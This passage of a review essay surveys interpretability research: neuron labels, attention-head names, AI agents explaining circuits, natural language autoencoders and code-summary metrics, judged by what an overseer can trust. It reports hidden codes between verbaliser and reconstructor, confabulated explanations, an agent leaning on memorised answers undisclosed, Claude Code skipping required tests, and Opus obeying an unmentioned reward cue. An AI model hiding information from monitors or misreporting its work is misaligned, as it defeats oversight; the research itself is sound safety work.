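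Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they chose neurons by their labels, the passages that activated them and their effects on the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods. In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, choosing neurons by label had mostly been no better than choosing them at random.

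Individual neurons matter more in circuit research than they did a few years ago, when much of the field was moving to learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as one widely used kind of learned feature, and they traced circuits on the neurons themselves. Working on neurons directly avoids the errors that a stand-in network introduces, but each neuron in the circuit still needs a label.

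The strongest recent scores for such labels come from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight Chinese model. AI agents ran experiments on its neurons and wrote the descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to decide whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
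- A simulator predicted the neuron's activation token by token. Where the neuron was strongly active, these predictions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing it.
- A language model wrote new text to match the description. Some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 per cent is less impressive than it looks because random text rarely contains near misses, as Huang and colleagues noted in 2023. A label that covers "2001" by mistake would usually pass. The simulation result is better evidence because it measures whether the description preserves what the neuron does for the model. That result is also much better than the one for Pythia, but the Pythia experiment replaced a whole layer at once, so thousands of small errors could build up. Repairing one neuron while the rest of the network works normally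 is easier.

Tigges and colleagues also give a reason to judge labels mainly on strong activations. When they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the model's main group of neurons, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. If GPT-2 XL is similar, some of the errors Huang and colleagues counted involved activations that hardly affected the model. A label that is accurate only for strong activations may then be good enough for most purposes, provided the summary says that it applies only to those.

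### The neuron for cats and cars

A label can change even when the network stays the same. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited it as evidence that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same neuron.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that he and others had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, had the original idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

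Both labels fit the images that made the neuron famous, but they imply different responses to other images. If the neuron detects a V shape, it should respond to one on an object that is neither a cat nor a car, and respond less to a cat or car photographed from an angle that hides the V. To an overseer, "cats and cars" would suggest that the network has combined two things for no reason a person could follow, and that no short description of a neuron can therefore be trusted. "V shape" would suggest that the neuron has a single, ordinary function, and that the people who labelled it had named whole objects instead of the shape they share.

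Cammarata thinks this kind of mistake is common. He describes neurons in language models whose role starts narrow and broadens during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think these were unrelated. He also describes a neuron for the Titanic that appeared to have unrelated roles. It was often detecting that "boat" came next, which the labelling tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

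Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of another open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, if the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range count separately. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He warns against relying on the exact figures, because they depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one function. The V shape shows how much the second choice matters, since a better description turned two functions into one.

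*Media Monitor* also summarises the replies of three other researchers:

- Chris Potts of Stanford, one of Huang's co-authors in 2023, thinks that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.
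- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall outlook for interpretability.

Potts's objection is somewhat weaker now that Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, have published their November measurements. Hilton's objection is harder to answer, and it is compatible with most of what Cammarata reports. Even if 90 per cent of neurons have one job each, a list of those jobs doesn't explain how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question. His work gives someone judging a circuit summary more reason to expect better labels for the parts than to trust an account of how the parts work together.

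### When an attention head gets a name

Researchers usually name attention heads after what they do in one task, and people then use the name without mentioning the task. In a study of name completion in Pythia-160M, researchers described head 2.6 as a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports that when this head was checked on 150 examples of general text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of them.

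"Previous-token head" sounds like a fixed property of the head. "Often attends to the previous token" would fit the new data better and is only a few words longer. The original label may still be right for its own task, and 42 per cent is not trivial, since most passages offer many other tokens to attend to.

The check came about because an AI agent's description conflicted with the published label. Haklay and colleagues had built the agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to see whether it could rediscover what experts had found in six circuits. It studied one component at a time, making about 14 calls per component to tools that let it inspect attention patterns, patch activations and write new prompts. The researchers then used GPT-5 to judge which of the experts' descriptions each of the agent's matched.

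The agent often agreed with the experts, but so did a version of Claude that received a fixed set of results and had to answer in one go. Haklay and colleagues suspected that both were partly remembering the answers. When they asked Claude about the name-completion circuit without giving it any data, it listed the classes of heads with their layer and head numbers, though it added two heads to the duplicate-token class that the original account doesn't place there. During the experiments it had never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms, so a reader would have seen no sign that memory was involved.

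To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers scrambled the experimental results to varying degrees. Its accuracy dropped sharply once scrambled data made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, so it did use the evidence. Below that level its accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude could still see the pattern through the noise or because it already knew the answer. Agreement with a published account therefore can't show how much Claude used the evidence. On less famous circuits, it could sometimes guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone.

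### Testing labels by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues therefore looked for a test that needs no published answer. If two heads really do the same job, exchanging them should make little difference to the model. An attention head has two sets of weights that can be exchanged separately. One set decides which tokens the head attends to, and the other decides what it copies from them. The test works as follows:

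1. Exchange the first set of weights between two heads, and measure how much the model's predictions for the next token change, averaged over 40 prompts.
2. Do the same with the second set.
3. Take the average of the two changes as the distance between the heads.
4. Check whether heads with the same label are closer to one another than to heads with a different label.

For step 4 they used the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a set of groups fits the distances. If a is a head's average distance to the others in its own group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

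(b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

The average over all heads lies between −1 and 1. A positive value means that the grouping reflects real similarities in behaviour.

| Task and model | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Name completion, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
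| Colours of objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Contents of boxes, Llama-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The experts' groups are clearly better than random ones, but none is tight. Even in the most closely studied circuit, the score is 0.21. This suggests that heads with the same name are only roughly interchangeable, and that a summary that treats "the name movers" as identical hides real differences. On average, the agent's groups were worse than the experts' in every task, though some runs did better than this average.

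The test checks how heads are grouped, not whether their labels are accurate, so a group of very similar heads would score well even if its label were nonsense. Heads that do little on the chosen prompts could also get a misleadingly good score, because exchanging two of them changes almost nothing, even if they do different things on other prompts. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a first step that covers only some of the problems they found.

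### Right about the task, wrong about the parts

Another way to rule out memory is to use circuits whose workings are known in advance but have never been explained in print. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out simple programs, such as sorting a list or working out what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The programs show what each part should do. The circuits have 163 components in total, about two each on average.

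Their system, HyVE, gives a language model the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. For each component, the model runs code to observe it, proposes what it does, and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test fails, the model can try again, up to three proposals in all. Finally, it describes each component and the task as a whole. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the descriptions. Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE with these two models and two others, so each grader sometimes grades its own work. Only the lower grade counts, partly to reduce the effect of any bias this causes. In a sample that people also graded, their grades agreed well with the models' grades.

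| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-task descriptions judged right | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Average quality of component descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Components placed in the right one of five categories | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

With Gemini, HyVE described 83 per cent of the tasks correctly but scored only 0.59 for its descriptions of the components. A partly correct description earns half a point, so between 18 and 59 per cent of the component descriptions were fully correct. The figure is 18 per cent if all the others were partly correct, and 59 per cent if none were. The category scores are higher but easier to get, since a system that always chose the most common category would be right 44 per cent of the time.

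The gap between the two kinds of description probably arises because the examples reveal a lot about the task. If a model turns 2, 4, 6 into 6, 12, 18, and other lists follow the same pattern, anyone can work out that it multiplies each number by the length of the list without looking inside the model. In that circuit, the first MLP layer computes the length of the list, but an agent proposed that it "applies a non-linear transformation to each token". That description is vague enough to fit almost any MLP layer, and the agent's planned test wouldn't have checked it.

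Khan and colleagues saw the same problem when they gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. Claude Code described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did with the same underlying model, but it intervened in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it never loaded the model it was supposed to explain.

Some summaries combine a task with a mechanism, such as "The model multiplies each number by the length of the list, using its first layer to transform the tokens." A reader who checks the task against the model's behaviour will find that it is correct. That will make the mechanism more believable, although a correct description of the task is little evidence for it. The task description is enough for an overseer who only wants to know what the model does, but one who plans to remove or monitor a component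 also needs the mechanism, which HyVE got wrong more often than the task.

Without the testing stage, HyVE described a smaller share of tasks correctly with every model, and the share fell by 14 percentage points with Gemini. The stronger models usually proposed something that fitted their observations, and failed later. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code didn't run. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code nearly always ran, but its tests were often indirect or incomplete. Khan and colleagues expect better tools to prevent many of the coding errors, and newer models may make fewer of them.

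They also tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, that adds three numbers. Three people rated the descriptions of its ten components:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best component descriptions for the small transformers, by a narrow margin, but by far the worst for this circuit. One circuit isn't enough to rank the models. Gemini did badly here because some of the circuit's components contain information about the answer without affecting it much, and it often described them as causes. Khan and colleagues recommend that people accept an agent's explanation only after a successful causal test, and that failed or incomplete tests stay visible to reviewers. In a one-line label, a tested role and an untested guess look the same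 unless the writer adds a word such as "untested".

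## Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder takes a network's activation at one token of a text and describes it in a few short paragraphs, with no need to label features or prune a graph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026. They built autoencoders for three Claude models and released others for open models. Each description gets an automatic score, so researchers can shorten a description and measure how the score changes.

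### From activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of the same language model. The target, which is the model under study, stays fixed. The verbaliser receives one of the target's activations in place of a word in its prompt, and writes an explanation. The reconstructor reads only that explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Both are trained to reduce one quantity, the reconstruction error:

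loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between them. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained instead:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5, and the autoencoder's error is 0.15. The fraction is then 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5, or 0.7. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

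Training has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at random points. For each, it describes what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4.
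2. **Joint training.** The verbaliser writes explanations of new activations and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor rebuilds them more accurately. The reconstructor learns from its errors at the same time. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from the style it learned in the warm start. The finished Claude autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not reward statements for being true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the verbaliser's output became nonsense while the fraction of variance explained went up. The readable English comes from Claude's summaries and the penalty. Claude wrote those summaries from the text, without seeing any activations, so the verbaliser begins by imitating another model's guesses.

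### A state and not a circuit

An explanation of this kind describes what the network holds at one layer and one token. It does not identify the heads or neurons that produced that state, or how later layers use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't reveal what algorithm a model runs. In the name-completion task, an ideal explanation at the last word might mention that "Mary" is likely to come next, but it would not mention the four S-inhibition heads or the backup heads that make removing the name movers almost harmless.

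Most of the six kinds of causal detail are therefore missing before anyone shortens the text. If the fraction of variance explained is 0.7, 30 per cent of the variance in the activation is unexplained. This figure does not measure how much of the model's behaviour is unexplained, because a component of the activation that varies little could still decide the answer. Only an intervention can show an effect on behaviour, as with the edited explanation that changed Opus 4.6's rhyme about half the time.

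### What a shorter explanation loses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote finished explanations and gave the new versions to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points lowered the fraction of variance explained only slightly. Condensing them to two or three sentences lowered it substantially, as did removing contradictory claims to make the text more coherent.

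The rewrites were a test for steganography, a hidden code that the reconstructor could read and people couldn't. If the information had been in odd word choices or in the order of the points, a paraphrase or a shuffle would have destroyed it. The researchers concluded that there was little sign of a code. In their view, the two damaging rewrites removed real information, so some loss was to be expected.

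That reading is sensible, but the coherence result counts against treating the score as a measure of quality. The score fell even though the rewrite made the explanation easier for a person to use and probably removed some false claims, since contradictory claims can't all be true.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a similar test on a public autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. This test's score is based on the angle between the original and rebuilt activations, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Unaltered explanations scored 0.84.

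| Change to the explanation | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Hide function words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle all the words | 37% |
| Hide content words | 4% |

The reconstructor evidently relies on the meaning of the content words, which are what a summary has to cut.

Some parts of an explanation matter much more than others, though. The open-model explanations usually have three paragraphs, and the last one is about the final token. *some observations about nla explanations*, an informal study of these autoencoders, found that removing the first two paragraphs worsened the reconstruction only slightly, while removing only the last worsened it far more. Another group trained a Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder from the start on last paragraphs alone, and it reached 0.67, versus 0.70 with all three paragraphs.

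A short explanation can score almost as well as a long one if it keeps the information needed to reconstruct the activation. An overseer needs different information. If a text about fitness training breaks off at "exer", the most useful statement for reconstructing the activation is that the text ends in "exer". An overseer would rather know the topic, or whether the model represents something that its output leaves out. A summary written for the overseer could lose most of its score and still contain everything relevant to the overseer's decision.

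### How many of the claims are true

Autoencoders tend to confabulate, making fluent claims that nothing in the input or the network supports. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out its claims about the input and checked them against the text.

| Type of claim | Example | Share that were true |
|---|---|---|
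| Theme | The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For instance, one explanation named a real chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the passage didn't mention. Haiku sometimes misjudged claims, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between themes and specifics is large.

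The researchers found two partial ways to tell true claims from false ones. First, they ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text, and claims that appeared in several of the ten explanations were more likely to be true. Second, they removed a claim and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage on average than removing false ones, and removing false but relevant claims did more damage than removing unrelated ones. Both differences were too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

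Anthropic therefore advises reading the explanations for themes instead of single claims, and confirming findings by other methods. This is reasonable, but it gives up much of the explanations' appeal. A theme such as "the text concerns Korean history" is fairly reliable, but anyone with the text already knows it. An overseer would learn more from a specific claim about something that isn't in the text, such as a plan or a suspicion. Nobody can check such a claim against the input, so these accuracy figures don't cover it.

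### Starting from false statements

Even if the warm start teaches the verbaliser what to write about, joint training might correct its errors. In August 2026, another group of researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B using Anthropic's published code. They trained one autoencoder normally. For the warm start of a second, they used summaries that Claude had been asked to make false but related to each text. One summary described a workshop on Latin American textile art as being about a craft from Portuguese fishing villages. The joint training was the same for both autoencoders.

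Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in explanations of 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit to claims that were partly right. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text.

| Measure | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained from Claude's own summaries, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained by the finished autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
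| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with the false start almost caught up with the normal version on reconstruction, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Joint training made it slightly more truthful and the normal version considerably less so. Their reconstruction scores differed by only 0.02, but the normal version was roughly eleven times as accurate.

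The researchers suggest two explanations. First, a few true statements may be enough to rebuild most of the activation. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, and the final token matters most for reconstruction. Second, the false statements may have varied systematically with the text. If texts about dogs reliably led to false claims about wolves, for example, the reconstructor could learn that "wolves" means dogs.

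In a variation on the experiment, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to all of Claude's summaries, and the verbaliser learned to repeat it. The sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, about an eighth of the total, because it was the same for every activation and so took up space without helping the reconstructor. The training penalises text that carries no information about the activation, but a false statement that varies with the activation can survive.

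In response to a reader's question, one of the researchers replaced Claude's descriptions in the warm start with the last 64 tokens of the text itself. Given the exact quotation, the reconstructor reached 0.81, better than any of the finished autoencoders on this model. This makes sense because the reconstructor is a shortened copy of the target and can nearly recompute the activation from the same input. The verbaliser was poor at quoting, so the two together scored only 0.19 after the warm start. Joint training raised this to 0.67, and the verbaliser's output then resembled invented passages on roughly the right topic. This was a quick follow-up in which the researcher expressed limited confidence, but it produced a third style of text, neither a true description nor a false one, with almost the same score.

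These results come from one small, fairly old model, trained on 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's configuration. The normal version's explanations were wrong most of the time, and the version it was compared with was even less accurate. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder was far more accurate, although it explained a lower fraction of variance (0.61). This comparison is loose because the models, judges and texts all differed, but it doesn't support the idea that explaining more variance makes the explanations more accurate.

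Evidence suggests that training makes explanations more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained facts that the activation should encode, such as a user's occupation, and performance rose with training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83 to 86 per cent for Opus 4.6's autoencoder on one classification test. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, and writing quality declined. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that performance on all their tests improved early in training, but long training could worsen it on some of the tests based on auditing tasks. They also reduced the number of false claims by extending the method, and improved performance by letting the autoencoder use several layers and token positions.

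### Identifying a state without describing it

The false-start result parallels a point from philosophy, that a description can be good enough to pick something out without being true of it. Someone at a party can correctly identify a guest as "the man drinking champagne" even though his glass contains water. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction rewards a description only for picking out its target.

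In a hypothetical example, an explanation makes two claims about a state: that apologetic words such as "sorry" trigger it, and that it is where the model chooses to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If someone replaces the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only as far as the new wording changes the rebuilt activation. An intervention could distinguish the two accounts, because they predict different effects on the model's behaviour.

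Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured something similar on a public Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder:

1. Take the autoencoder's explanation of a conversation and treat it as true.
2. Have another model write rivals that change a single claim. In one case, "trademark" became "copyright" and the other eight claims stayed the same.
3. Give each version to the reconstructor, and check which one leads to an activation closer to the real one.

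The original explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with one claim changed only 60.2 per cent of the time, and the 95 per cent interval of 47 to 73 includes chance. Making one claim false increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to wording than to whether the claims were true.

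The test favours the autoencoder in one respect, because the reconstructor's output is compared with the real activation, which a human reader never sees. But treating the original explanation as true is a serious weakness. These autoencoders are often wrong about specifics, so in some comparisons both claims were probably false, which would push the result towards chance. The rival explanations also differed only on facts about the conversation, which a person could check by reading it.

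Dingeto tested which claims the reconstruction depends on by replacing each of 1,517 specific claims in explanations of web text with a false alternative. This noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2 per cent of the claims. The true share is probably higher, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the share would still be below 10 per cent.

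Many of the specifics don't seem to be in the activation. Simple probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. A verbaliser trained to imitate Claude's detailed summaries has to write something specific whether or not the activation contains it. This probably explains many of the confabulations.

Dingeto also found the kind of code that Anthropic had looked for, but only in tiny models trained on made-up stories. In one example, the story put Mia in a forest with a compass. The verbaliser wrote that she was at the market with a mirror, and the reconstruction was nearly perfect. Changing "mirror" to another object made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor was relying on the false word. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. A reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output depended far less on the false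 words, which suggests that the verbaliser and its original reconstructor had developed a private convention.

On the Qwen autoencoder, by contrast, Denamganaï found that rewording by an outside model typically did little damage, which agrees with Anthropic's results for Claude. Private codes are therefore more a risk to keep testing for than an established problem in the released tools. They would be hard to notice without such a test, because a sentence like "Mia is carrying a mirror" reads as ordinary English.

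### Reading the network or guessing from the text

Even a true explanation might not come from the network's own processing. The verbaliser is a complete language model, so if an activation contains enough information about the recent text, the verbaliser could work out the text and then speculate about it. The explanation would be true about the input and plausible about the model, even though the verbaliser had no special access to what the model was doing.

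Many tests can't rule out guesswork. According to Dingeto, a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that many of the tasks used to test such methods can be solved without the target model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all their tests of informativeness. They use those tests to compare autoencoders with one another, which doesn't require ruling out guesswork.

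More convincing tests use information that the text doesn't contain. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 12 models trained, with other researchers' methods, to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The verbalisers had been trained on the original models, not these altered versions, yet they named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. They can't have copied the word from the text, but they might have inferred it from the hints, as most readers could from "it lights up the night sky".

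*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that should reduce this problem. The researchers subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's and verbalised the difference. If both models process the same text, much of what they represent about it should cancel out, leaving what the secret training added. The explanations revealed the secret word for most of the altered models. This is some of the best evidence that a verbaliser can report a property of the network, although a secret word is much simpler to report than a strategy or a motive.

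Editing an explanation provides another kind of evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the explanations. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanations and applied the edit to the model as in the rhyme experiment. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind.

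The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making a particular answer more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but point out that a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of answer, might respond in the same way. The experiment is also fragile, because the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't appear in the public version of Opus.

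Whether a summary says the model "represents" or "believes" that even numbers earn a reward could affect how much intent an overseer attributes to the model. The intervention supports the weaker claim, that the model represents this. But "believes" is the more natural summary, and Anthropic's public post encourages it by presenting the method as a way of turning Claude's "thoughts" into text.

### Asking an activation a question

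An autoencoder's explanation may not cover what an overseer wants to know. The overseer can instead use an activation oracle, a model trained to answer specific questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in or whether the activation represents the conversation as a possible test. The oracle's training examples come from conversations where researchers already know the answer, for instance because the conversation includes an earlier instruction to talk about quantum mechanics.

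The question makes the answer more relevant, but the oracle can also use it to guess. If an overseer asks whether the network represents the user as Russian, the oracle could easily make up a "yes". An unprompted explanation that keeps mentioning Russian is better evidence, because nothing in the verbaliser's instructions suggested it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found both problems when they turned Opus 4.6's verbaliser into an oracle. Small changes in a question's wording raised or lowered test scores by about 10 per cent. In one test, they asked the oracle why the model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, and it confidently explained why a brand name was memorable. The researchers thought such errors were harder to spot than an autoencoder's, and noted that their narrow training data had probably made the errors worse.

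Oracles that started from a verbaliser trained as part of an autoencoder did better than one that started from the ordinary model, but additional autoencoder training didn't consistently improve them. Training the model to reproduce the tokens just before the activation took much less compute and was often about as good. These tests may therefore measure, in large part, the ability to recover the input.

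Some researchers have asked models to report on themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by Lindsey in which off-the-shelf models could sometimes name a concept that the experimenter had inserted into their activations, so the right answer was known. Other projects train models on labelled examples to predict how a fine-tuned version will behave or what a feature stands for. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), which Dingeto cites, Guo, Ruis and colleagues found that a model's trained self-explanations could follow later changes in its behaviour even though the training examples stayed the same.

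These reports describe the model's contents or behaviour more than its mechanisms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that future systems could predict, in words, what an activation patching experiment would show. A prediction such as "replacing this activation would change Rome to Paris" would be a causal claim that researchers could test by running the experiment.

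## Summaries of computer programs

Programmers have long written one-sentence summaries of code, usually as comments, and language models now write many of them. They are a useful comparison for circuit summaries because a program's behaviour is exactly defined. Anyone who doubts a summary of a program can test it by running the program on a suitable input. A researcher checking a summary of a circuit must first choose prompts, replacement values and a measure of the behaviour, and each choice can change the answer.

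### A sentence and the case it hides

This function, written in the language Python, averages a list of readings:

```python
def average(readings):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for r in readings:
        if r is not None:
            total += r
            count += 1
    if count == 0:
        return 0
    return total / count
```

A typical summary of a function would be "Returns the average of the readings, ignoring missing ones." If the readings are 4, a missing value and 8, the function returns 6, as a reader would expect. If every reading is missing, it returns 0, which a reader couldn't learn from the summary.

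If the readings are temperatures from a cold store, a store whose thermometer has failed gives the same result as one at exactly 0 °C. An overseer deciding whether to connect the function to an alarm needs to know this, though someone who wants monthly averages from hundreds of readings probably doesn't. The sentence is true, but it leaves out an input on which the function does something a reader wouldn't expect.

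### What the standard scores compare

Researchers who build automatic summarisers need to score thousands of sentences, so they rarely check each one against the code. They usually score a summary by comparing it with a reference, normally the comment that the original programmer wrote.

| Score | What it compares |
|---|---|
| BLEU | The share of the summary's words and short phrases that also appear in the reference |
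| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words that appears in the same order in both |
| METEOR | Matching words, including words with the same stem and synonyms |
| Embedding similarity | Two lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the two sentences |
| Grading by a language model | The summary and the code, according to the grader's own reading of both |

BLEU comes from machine translation. For phrases of n words, it is

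BLEUₙ = phrases in the summary that also appear in the reference ÷ all phrases in the summary

The full score usually combines phrases of one to four words and penalises very short summaries. Single words are enough to show the problem. If the sentence about averages is the reference, three other summaries score as follows:

| Summary | Accurate? | BLEU₁ |
|---|---|---|
| "Returns the average of the readings, counting missing ones" | No | 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89 |
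| "Returns the average of the readings, ignoring missing ones, or 0 if all are missing" | Yes, and includes the hidden case | 9 ÷ 15 = 0.60 |
| "Computes the mean value while skipping blank entries" | Yes | 1 ÷ 8 = 0.13 |

The false summary scores highest, and the summary that would help the cold store's owner loses points for its extra words.

*Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks* (Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova, 2021) compared automatic metrics with ratings from 226 people. When two summarisers differed by less than 2 points on a metric, the higher score did not reliably mean better summaries, yet researchers had often used such small gains to rank summarisers. For differences of 2 to 5 points, METEOR became highly reliable but BLEU did not.

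Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, paid 30 professional programmers to judge summaries of 210 Java methods (functions that belong to a class). The programmers' ratings of how similar a summary was to its reference had a correlation of 0.82 with the best embedding score and 0.72 with BLEU.

But similarity to a human reference is only a useful measure if the reference is good. Programmers rated machine-written summaries as more accurate than the human references, with averages of 2.64 and 3.05 on a scale from 1 (strongly agree that the summary is accurate) to 4 (strongly disagree). They found the references more complete, however. For a method called `buildSpatialQueryString`, the machine-written summary was "build a query from the given string", which mostly repeats the name. The human comment included the details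 that the query was spatial and used the syntax of a particular plugin.

Two sentences can also have similar embeddings despite an important difference in meaning. Haque and colleagues give "gracefully shutdown the application" and "exits the event" as an example of sentences with clearly similar meanings. But "gracefully" may be the most important word to someone who wants to know whether a program saves its data before it closes.

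A language model can grade a summary against the code itself, without a reference summary. In *TREAT* (2025), a set of tests for code models, a GPT-4o grader gave summaries by GPT-5 an average of 98.4 per cent and human-written ones 44.6 per cent. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compared five model graders with nine people on about 1,200 summaries and found that even the best grader, GPT-4-turbo, often misjudged quality. Other researchers have found closer agreement between model graders and people, but also signs that models favour their own summaries.

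### Programmers who had to use the summaries

People's ratings of a summary may differ from how much it helps them. Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues tested this directly in *A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization* (2020). Of their 45 participants, 35 were undergraduates and the other 10 were graduate students or professionals with less than five years' experience.

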